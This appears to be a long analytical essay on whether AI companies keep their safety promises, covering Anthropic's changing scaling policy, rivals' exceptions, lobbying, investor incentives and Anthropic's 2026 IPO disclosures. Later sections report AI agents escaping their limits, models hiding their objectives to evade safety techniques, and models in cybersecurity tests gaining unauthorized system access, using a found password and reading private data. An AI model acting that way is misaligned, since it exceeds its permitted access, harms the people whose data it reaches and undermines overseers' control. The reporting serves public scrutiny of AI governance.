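Anthropic's promise to pause had an exception in a footnote. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, traces how that exception grew. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. In October 2024, the company widened the exception to cover any rival that passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent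 safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the US government to act. After that change, the promise depended on competitors' conduct, though many readers still thought it was unconditional.

The policy faced one real test before 2026. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, although its tests couldn't show for certain that its models had reached the threshold. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had done this at reasonable cost. So it kept a promise that had become moderately expensive, even though it could have cited the ambiguous evidence as a reason to wait.

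But earlier that month, Anthropic had also narrowed the promise. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the required security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as an employee skilled enough to steal a model. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could do this, and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past a model's filters. That may well be right, but a company will rarely have to break a rule if it can edit the rule just before it applies.

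### What Anthropic dropped in 2026

Anthropic removed the promise to pause in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, mainly because rivals would not stop. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, so it dropped the promise before it had been tested.

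Anthropic gave other reasons too. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not call them safe, but the results did not prove that they were dangerous. Slower laboratory studies might have settled the question, but more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. Anthropic also said the federal government was more interested in competitiveness than in safety. It cited a RAND report's judgment that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" without government help.

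| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A more dangerous model whose safeguards aren't ready | Pause, unless a rival's conduct triggers the exception | No general promise to pause |
| Protection against theft by hostile governments | Anthropic's own requirement at higher thresholds | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that can do all the work of a junior researcher | Anthropic must explain how it has made the risk acceptable | No separate threshold |
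| Current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Public account of the risks | Mostly in reports on individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |
| Future safety work | Broad standards, largely undefined | A public list of specific goals, which are not binding |

Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but later changed their minds. They still think that Anthropic has become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have shown convincingly that the company thought the danger was serious, and might have pushed governments to act. A report in which the company calls the risk too high and then justifies the release won't get the same reaction. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, many of them modeled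 on Anthropic's, and some might now weaken their commitments as Anthropic did without adopting the new reports. Williams and Freund also think that Anthropic could have made more firm promises without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

They argue in the policy's favor that admitting a constraint is better than making a promise nobody will keep. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If the company had left the promise in place and then used the exception, it would have had a reason to claim that its own model added little to the danger, even if that wasn't true.

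The old rule also discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had reached a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tests leave a 50 percent chance that a model has crossed it, and that declaring this would mean a pause costing $5 billion. A manager could avoid that cost without lying by repeatedly asking for more tests. Under the new policy, admitting danger costs the company less, so it has less reason to avoid doing so. The public also benefits less from the admission, because Anthropic may release the model anyway.

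### When Anthropic still promises to wait

Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, was still current in early December, according to Anthropic. It contains some promises to delay, but they apply only to models that Anthropic calls "highly capable". A model meets that definition if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the automation of research has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. What Anthropic must then do depends on its rivals:

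| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All rivals with such models have strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
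| Rivals are close and at least one is careless | No specific promise, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

Anthropic has promised to delay in the two situations where it would lose least by delaying. If it has a clear lead, it can wait without losing first place, and if its rivals are all careful, it gives up little by being careful too. It would lose most by delaying when it has no clear lead and some rivals aren't careful. That situation is also the most likely, if Amodei is right that the leading US companies are seldom more than a few months apart. The policy doesn't make clear what Anthropic would do then.

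The company has revised version 3.0 four times. In April 2026, it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, demand an outside review of a risk report and veto the choice of reviewers. Until July, it shared the full reports with all staff who have regular clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, and most staff get a version with a few sensitive details removed.

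The July revision also made clear that the second part of Anthropic's threshold depends on the overall pace of progress. If AI tools double the speed of research while a chip shortage halves it, progress looks normal and the model has not crossed that part of the threshold, even though AI has transformed the work. Anthropic reasons that progress might then continue at the same pace instead of accelerating. This is a sensible way to detect runaway progress, but researchers in that position could still be relying on AI for work they struggle to check.

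The definition matters because Anthropic must get an outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if Anthropic both concludes that a model is highly capable and removes important information from the public report. Anthropic therefore still has an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold, though a weaker one than before, because doing so can still lead to outside review and delays.

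Just before its public offering in November, Anthropic said that it had activated part of its safety policy, according to a Financial Times report cited in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The timing was inconvenient because the announcement could alarm investors, though a company that sells shares can also get into legal trouble for hiding important facts.

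Anthropic has met at least one of its non-binding goals early. It aimed to have, by January 2027, an automated system that could find ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company had built such a system by October 2026. The goal was difficult, but reaching it didn't require Anthropic to hold back a product.

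### Rivals have exceptions too

OpenAI added a similar exception to its framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

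Google DeepMind went further in its 2025 framework. It presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organizations adopted them too. Anthropic moved toward the same position a year later, when it moved its most expensive safeguards into a list of industry-wide recommendations.

Exceptions like these mean that one careless developer can weaken every company's promises. If a fourth company releases a dangerous model without safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, and Google DeepMind can then cite both companies as grounds for doing the same. OpenAI's condition does little to limit this, because it compares OpenAI with the company that has behaved worst.

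Conditional promises can help keep companies at a safe pace through the threat of a matching response, if companies can see what their rivals are doing. But the exceptions cover only rivals who do less than expected, which makes Anthropic's promises to match careful rivals unusual.

### How many promises do companies keep?

Frameworks with exceptions are hard to break, so it helps to look at simpler promises. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to allow outside testing of their models and to protect model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. In the 2025 paper *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into a detailed scoring guide and graded each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

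The average score was about 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word, because Wang and colleagues could grade only public evidence. A company might guard its models well and say nothing about it, since a description of its defenses could help a thief. The group also included companies such as Adobe and Palantir, which don't compete to build the most capable models. And most of the commitments required little sacrifice. Publishing a report on a model's limitations is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a fifth of a company's compute, which OpenAI had promised its superalignment team. By several insiders' accounts, the team got nowhere near that much, yet OpenAI came first in this study.

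The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, grades developers more broadly in its AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, seven expert reviewers judged companies on 37 indicators, and no company got more than a C+. The grades compare a company's safety practices with what the reviewers think is necessary, so they don't directly show whether the company kept its promises. A company that promised little and kept its word could still get a D.

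The institute also campaigns for AI regulation, and poor grades support its case. In 2023, it organized an open letter that called for a six-month pause in AI development. In May 2026, its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*). In November, the institute publicized a condemnation of Anthropic for racing toward AI that improves itself.

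Outside reviewers award the grades, which gives some protection against bias, but the institute chooses the reviewers and the indicators. The ranking of the companies is probably more reliable than their grades, since a strict panel would give every company a lower grade. A second panel, chosen by the developers, could grade the same evidence. If it gave the best company a B+ and kept the same ranking, that would show that the two sides agree on which companies are safer but disagree about how much safety is enough.

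### From an employees' letter to the White House

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies publicly took up Anthropic's argument that no company could slow down alone. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they warned that their employers believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

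The signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, so a person could sign the letter without wanting to slow down now. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies within hours. Endorsing it required them to give up almost nothing. The AI Daily Brief newsletter saw merit in several criticisms of the letter, including that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the industry could stop on its own.

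Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the usual answer to that objection in its title. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. But John Schulman, one of the signatories, thought companies needn't leave everything to the government and wanted them to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily.

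Security failures strengthened the letter's case. After AI agents escaped their limits in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a nonprofit on AI standards, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

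In September, Amodei called for slower AI development in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and leaders at OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI also spoke in favor of slowing down. Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, democratic governments would work with the industry to govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed to the first step, the only one a company can take alone.

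Competition law got in the way of the rest. US law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and an agreement to delay new models could look like one. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety, but he didn't get it. Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement. Even if the case fails, company lawyers now have a reason to advise executives to say less.

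The legal problem excuses only some inaction, because a company doesn't need a waiver to delay its own model or to support a law that would slow everybody down.

On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The signatories called it "morally binding" and left open turning it into law later (Webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, and the same day he backed a rapid expansion of data centers (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

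Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Two months after employees asked for a way to slow down, their employers agreed to better controls without slowing development. The audits could still be useful, because somebody inside the companies would have to check compliance with any later limit on speed.

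Anthropic returned to the question of speed in October, when it announced that it would propose a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). On November 30, Amodei published the outline of a law and announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model.

### Has any company slowed down at its own expense?

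A delay is good evidence of sincerity if the company chose it freely and lost something by it. Most delays in 2026 meet only part of that test. OpenAI's August pause and Anthropic's longer one both followed security failures, and a company whose agents have just broken into other people's systems would have reason to stop even if it cared only about money.

In October, Amodei defended Anthropic's record by pointing out that it had held Mythos back for four months and turned away companies controlled from China, according to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*. These are his best examples, and both decisions probably cost Anthropic sales. But neither required it to stop building more capable models, which is the sacrifice that matters most in a race.

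The six-week training delay comes closer, since it didn't follow an incident. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with the model's safety and security by January. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Those people are harder to replace than six weeks of computing time, because a developer can rent more chips but can't quickly hire another hundred experienced researchers.

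A delay could also benefit Anthropic by helping it keep worried employees. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Its share price rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, so the founders did not immediately lose wealth on paper.

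Anthropic's own proposals give the clearest measure of how competition affects its promises. Its chief executive, Amodei, wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will wait 14 days by itself, so the delay he thinks is right is four to six times as long as the one his company will accept while its rivals are free not to wait. One would expect this from a company that sincerely wants a common rule and fears losing its place without one, but a company that wanted credit for a small gesture could behave the same way.

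No AI developer has yet accepted a delay long enough to lose its place among the leaders. At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all still releasing or developing models near the front of the field. A company willing to give up first place for safety might have acted the same way so far, because no developer has publicly said that it faced that choice.

### What do companies ask lawmakers for?

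Lobbying can help distinguish those two kinds of company. A developer that can't slow down alone because of competition should want a law that slows everybody. If it says only common rules can work but lobbies for weak ones, it was probably using competition as an excuse.

Anthropic's record on this is mixed. Williams and Freund wrote in early 2026 that its efforts to get stronger regulation seemed to fall short of its own argument, though they acknowledged that the political climate was difficult. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill under discussion. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have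 overridden some state laws. Anthropic then called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The leaked bill's standard of imminent risk would have made it of little use for slowing a race. According to Lotz, Anthropic delayed its next model in November without any incident or credible concern of one. A government trying to order the same delay under the bill would probably have lost in court, because no catastrophe was imminent. The danger in a race builds up over many training runs, each of which may look acceptable by itself.

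Six weeks after the leak, Amodei asked for much more. He wants the law to require risk assessments, testing, audits, and third-party evaluators inside the companies. He also wants it to limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI and to provide a way to control the pace of the whole field. He would let states go further in most areas, and he opposes weakening companies' existing liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with him about the states and liability, but considers Anthropic's idea of good safety practice "woefully inadequate".

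Anthropic may have changed its mind under criticism, or it may have written the earlier bill to suit a Congress that wouldn't pass anything stronger. An executive can also be bolder in an essay than a lobbyist can in a draft law. Lawmakers will learn more about Anthropic's priorities by seeing which parts of its proposal it defends when they threaten to cut some of them.

OpenAI has also published proposals, in *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*. The company argues that democratic processes should decide how society manages advanced AI, and that the US government has abilities no private company can match, such as access to classified intelligence. Its proposals include tests for severe risks, comparable reports from all developers and third-party audits. A critique in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the most important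 requirements depend on earlier steps that OpenAI doesn't spell out. An audit, for example, needs an agreed standard and somebody qualified to apply it, so a company could sincerely support such a plan and still face no real audits for years.

Pressure from elsewhere in the industry has weakened some rules. In May 2026, a draft presidential order would have given the government 90 days to review powerful models. Trump delayed signing it after the industry and investors, including his former adviser David Sacks, objected, and the order he signed allowed 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Even the shorter period is longer than most outside testers have had with a new model. The industry is divided on regulation, with some investors and companies opposing the rules that some developers request.

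Political donations show the same split. Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict state AI laws and favors a single national framework, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. The same month, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

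A national framework could be the common rule that developers say they need, so support for one isn't evidence of bad faith. How to judge that support depends on whether the national rules are stronger than the state laws they replace. OpenAI endorsed the employees' letter, but its president has helped to fund a group that campaigns against some of the strictest rules now on offer. Anthropic's donation fits its public position better, although $20 million is less than three hours of the company's sales at its third-quarter pace.

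Anthropic could clarify its position in the next draft of its bill. If the draft included the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposed, the company would be lobbying for a rule several times stricter than the one it has adopted voluntarily.

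## Do investors take long-term risks into account?

Even without a law, investors could slow a developer down by refusing to fund a faster schedule or by asking for proof of safety before each payment. Whether they would want to do so depends on how they make money from the developer, how long they plan to stay invested and what else they own.

### What each investor stands to lose

A venture fund usually lasts about ten years, after which it has to sell what it owns and return the money to its backers. Suppose a $1 billion fund puts $50 million into each of 20 companies. Twelve fail, seven return what the fund paid, and one returns 40 times as much. The fund ends up with $2.35 billion, $2 billion of it from one company. Now suppose one of these companies can choose between a cautious plan that is sure to triple the fund's stake to $150 million and a bold plan with a 10 percent chance of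 a 40-fold return and a 90 percent chance of ruin. The bold plan is worth $200 million on average, so the fund prefers it, even though the company would probably fail.

A fund that sells its shares in year 8 may still care about a disaster in year 15. If buyers expect the company to pay for the disaster, they will offer less for the shares, and the fund will lose money in year 8. But the price falls only for losses that buyers can foresee and the company will have to bear. Harm to strangers doesn't lower the price if no court will make the company pay for it, and a danger that only insiders know about gives them a reason to sell sooner.

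Cloud companies have longer commitments. Google's and Amazon's contracts with Anthropic run well into the 2030s, and a disaster that damaged the whole economy would hurt their other businesses. But they also earn money from every extra chip Anthropic uses. Chip suppliers have a similar interest, and *Anthropic Puts a Price on Its IPO* (Michael Parekh, 2026) reports that they planned to invest $26 billion when Anthropic went public. Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares. They could have more influence by withholding chips, but their contracts make that difficult.

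A lender gains nothing from a developer's success beyond repayment with interest. A lender owed $10 billion collects the same amount whether the developer ends up worth $1 trillion or $10 trillion. Shareholders might welcome a risky release that could double the company's value but adds 2 percentage points to the chance of bankruptcy. The same release would raise the lender's expected loss by up to $200 million. Lenders therefore have a reason to dislike gambles, but only until they have been repaid.

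Investors' main means of influence, financial pressure, can also push a developer to neglect long-term risks. Anthropic told investors that failing to meet some obligations could trigger defaults on others, speed up debt repayments and endanger its access to compute, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). A company facing that threat needs cash quickly, and the quickest way to get it may be to release a product.

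An index fund buys shares in nearly every large listed company, so it bears much of the damage that one company does to the others. In the earlier example, a developer worth $1 trillion can gain $12 billion from a release with a 1 percent chance of a $5 trillion disaster. Somebody who owned 5 percent of the developer and nothing else would expect to gain $100 million. But if half of the $5 trillion in damage would fall on other listed companies, an index fund that also owned 5 percent of those would expect to lose $1.25 billion on them. It should therefore oppose the release unless the release also made the other companies at least $23 billion better off.

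An index fund that owns all the competitors also has little reason to care which of them wins the race, so its "enmity", in Armstrong and colleagues' terms, is close to zero. For now, it can own only some of them directly, because OpenAI is still private. *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026) reports that ordinary savers may soon have a stake in Anthropic through index funds and 401(k) retirement plans.

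The fund's manager has much less at stake than its savers do. If the manager charges 0.05 percent a year, preventing a $1.15 billion loss adds $575,000 to its annual fees, which would hardly pay for a small team of AI experts. An index fund also can't threaten to sell, because it has to own whatever is in the index.

| Investor | What it gains from success | Reason to care about distant harm | Power to slow a developer |
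|---|---|---|---|
| Venture fund | A few enormous returns within about ten years | Weak, unless later buyers will pay less | Considerable while the company is young and short of money |
| Cloud supplier | Sales of compute and a higher share price | Moderate, because its other businesses could suffer | Controls the chips, but has contracts to supply them |
| Lender | Repayment and interest | Strong if harm could cause default, but only until repayment | Strong in a default, when it wants cash |
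| Index fund | A share of the whole economy's growth | Strong | Weak, especially where founders control the votes |

The investors with the best reason to worry about the long term thus have little power over the developers.

### What investors check before they pay

In *Silicon Shadows* (2023), Amnesty International USA and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre examined how investors check for harm to the public. They looked at ten leading venture capital firms that invest in generative AI and two startup accelerators, which give very young companies money and training. Only one of the 12 said it checked for human rights problems before investing. Three had publicly committed to considering responsible technology.

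Investors may ask questions in private, so the study could understate how much they check. It was also about human rights rather than catastrophes. But an investor who doesn't ask whether a product could harm people next year probably hasn't studied what it could do in 20 years.

Investors' contracts show which conditions they thought were worth including. SoftBank made half of its 2025 round depend on how OpenAI divided its profits. Google's later payments to Anthropic depend partly on revenue, and Amazon's depend on computing capacity. None of these conditions concerns safety, although a safety condition would be easy to write. For example, Google could withhold an installment until an outside evaluator had finished testing a model.

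Some early investors did care about the distant future. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who had long funded research on existential risk, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Such investors can help decide which developers exist. They have less influence once a company needs tens of billions of dollars, because few people who share their concerns have that much money.

Shareholders of public companies can also propose resolutions. In the United States these are usually not binding, but a large vote can embarrass a board. In 2024, a proposal for Apple to report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines won about 37.5 percent of the vote, and a similar one at Netflix won about 43 percent. Proposals for reports on AI-generated misinformation won about 17 percent at Meta and 18 percent at Alphabet.

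Those totals understate investors' interest, because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes and Alphabet's two main founders control just over half of Alphabet's. At Alphabet, 18 percent of the total is more than a third of the votes that the founders don't control. Many investors therefore wanted to know more about the effects of AI, but they asked mostly about near-term effects, such as false news and changes to people's jobs. Producing a report would also cost a company much less than giving up sales.

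### Do interest rates reveal what investors expect?

Investors' expectations might show up in prices even if investors never ask a developer about safety. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish propose a test using real interest rates, which are what lenders earn after inflation. They argue that these rates should rise if people expect AI either to make them very rich or to kill them.

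Either expectation gives people less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer savers more. A simplified version of the standard formula is:

real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + (γ × expected growth)

The number γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With 1 percent for impatience and γ equal to 1, the formula gives these rates:

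| What people expect | Growth per year | Chance of extinction per year | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The economy carries on as usual | 1.5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| AI makes growth explode | 10% | 0% | 11% |
| AI might kill everybody | 1.5% | 5% | 7.5% |

Long-term real rates were low when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in January 2023, so they concluded that markets did not expect either kind of transformative AI within about 30 years.

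An interest rate of 11 percent could reflect investors' hopes for an AI boom or their fear of extinction, because both raise rates. Share prices could help distinguish the two, since a boom would make some companies enormously valuable and extinction would make every company worthless. Government debt and the huge borrowing for data centers can also raise interest rates, whatever people believe about AGI.

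Low interest rates are weak evidence that investors have studied the danger and dismissed it. Someone who expects extinction in 2040 can't collect on a bet that it will happen. She can only benefit by borrowing money now and spending it, and no bank will lend her enough to change the interest rate on US government bonds. If most large investors have never thought about the question, rates will stay low even if the few who have are very worried.

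In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi compared US bond yields, the returns that investors demand, before and after major AI models came out in 2023 and 2024. If each release made AGI seem nearer, long-term yields should have risen. They typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

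The standard formula implies that investors either lowered their expectations of growth or came to think that extreme outcomes were less likely. This could happen even after an impressive release. Prices react to surprises, and investors who had thought a new model might transform the economy would be disappointed if it only wrote better code. They might also be relieved that it did nothing alarming, and we can't tell from the yields alone whether disappointment or relief moved them.

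Yields may also have fallen because workers who fear for their jobs save more, which lowers interest rates even if the economy as a whole is about to grow faster. The formula leaves this out because it represents everybody as one average person. Other economic news also came out in the weeks around each release, and two years contain few major releases to average over. The estimated effects add up to a drop in long-term yields of about 1.5 percentage points, from an average of around 4.25 percent. That is suspiciously large, because yields ended 2024 higher than they had started 2023, so other news would have had to push them up by more than AI pushed them down.

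*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) gives another reason for doubt. It replicates the result, then adds open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. Long-term yields rose by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the typical open release, and the total effect across open and closed releases was hard to distinguish from zero. Investors may think that open models have different consequences, perhaps because cheap copies spread the gains more widely. But a result that depends so much on which releases are counted can't support a strong claim about what investors expect from AI.

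### What Anthropic told its investors

Before investors bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026, the company had disclosed that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning appears in the risk factors of its prospectus, made public on October 26. By Nolan's count, these take up about 94 pages of a filing of roughly 300. Mills puts their length at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus.

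Anthropic acknowledged that its success depends on having the best models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures. It said models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, which may make it harder for the company to measure whether they behave as intended. Models now do a growing share of the company's research, including its safety research, and a model that misbehaves could undermine that work.

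But Anthropic also warned that more safety testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Investors who read both warnings learn that the company could lose money by being too careful or not careful enough, but not which risk it would choose.

Insurance would not solve the problem. Anthropic said that a catastrophic incident might exceed what any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. The company's insurance did not fully cover even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Anthropic has also given some uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses.

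The risk factors in a prospectus mainly protect the company that writes them. US law lets buyers sue if the prospectus leaves out something important, so lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of. Once Anthropic has warned buyers that AI could cause a catastrophe, a shareholder who loses money in one will find it hard to claim that the company misled her, but the warning doesn't oblige Anthropic to make a catastrophe less likely.

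The warnings still contain some information. A company can get into trouble for describing something as only a possibility when it has already happened, and Anthropic disclosed several actual incidents. According to Mills, four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and accessed a person's private information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own.

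The passage on extinction is vaguer and gives no probability. It begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice because it wants to sound like a normal company. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was much more direct, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

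Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, said he was worried about recursive self-improvement rather than current models. Mowshowitz reads the same process as the core of the business plan in Anthropic's prospectus, where the company says it will lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, Anthropic asked investors to fund what Hubinger fears most. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, said in a personal capacity that commercial pressure was one reason developers carried on.

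### Risks to investors and risks to everyone else

Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, objects in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026) that the prospectus leaves out most of the people who could be hurt. He points out that it covers job losses, rogue agents and other harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. He compared it with a register of 103 AI risks that he had assembled in a project with the charity Oxfam. The prospectus mentions people relying too much on AI once, in passing, and does not mention people losing their skills.

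Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", explaining who checks the AI's work and whether those people have enough time and authority to overrule it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti finds that the company's disclosures describe effort rather than results.

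Part of this criticism is about the purpose of a prospectus, which is to tell buyers how they might lose money. Some of his examples, such as a Dutch fraud algorithm that flagged innocent people, also have no evident connection to Anthropic. But the missing items are mostly medium-term harms, which AI companies and universities also neglect in their published research. His second document would be more useful to an index fund than to most shareholders, because the fund also owns shares in the banks and hospitals whose staff might lose their skills.

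OpenAI's investors have no public prospectus. The company filed a confidential draft in June 2026 without settling on a listing date, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). In November its president, Greg Brockman, said he expected the company to be ready to list in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026).

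### Did the warnings affect the price?

Anthropic's warnings didn't deter buyers. On November 10, the planned offering was 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Eight days later, Anthropic (2026) announced a larger offering of 980 million shares at $83, with about 956 million sold by the company and the rest by existing shareholders. The shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, even though US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

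Buyers may have taken the warnings for legal routine, but even one who believed them might have paid almost as much. Suppose she thinks a share will be worth $100 if humanity survives, and sees a 10 percent chance of extinction. The share is then worth $90 to her, and that $10 reduction is smaller than the price rise on the first day of trading. She would gain nothing by owning something else, since extinction would make that worthless too. The same is true of an AI researcher who fears extinction but keeps her shares.

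Share prices therefore do very little to discourage developers from risking extinction. If two developers would earn the same profits as long as humanity survives, investors have little financial reason to prefer the one less likely to cause extinction. Share prices should be better at discouraging a disaster that would ruin a developer but spare the rest of the economy, because investors could avoid that loss by owning something else.

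Professional analysts seem to spend more time on near-term problems than on long-term risks. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst wanted to know how much of the company's computing capacity for 2027 and 2028 was under contract, how much was under construction, and what would happen if it arrived late. The interviewer also asked about AI models going rogue, so such risks do come up in investment discussions, but the financial effects of late data centers are easier to estimate.

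The rise in Anthropic's share price after it delayed its next model counts against the idea that shareholders will punish any delay for safety, but it is weak evidence that they want one. Six weeks is a short delay for a company valued at more than a trillion dollars, and investors can also take a delay as a sign that the next model is remarkably powerful. Nolan reported that rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption, which the company had not confirmed, had spread over the weekend before the announcement. A longer delay that clearly reduced sales would be a much better test.

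### What frightened investors in the fall of 2026

Investors became frightened of AI that fall, but apparently not because of what it might do to humanity. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent on November 5, leaving it about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters reported that investors were worried about how companies would finance their AI spending, whether it would earn enough, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction.

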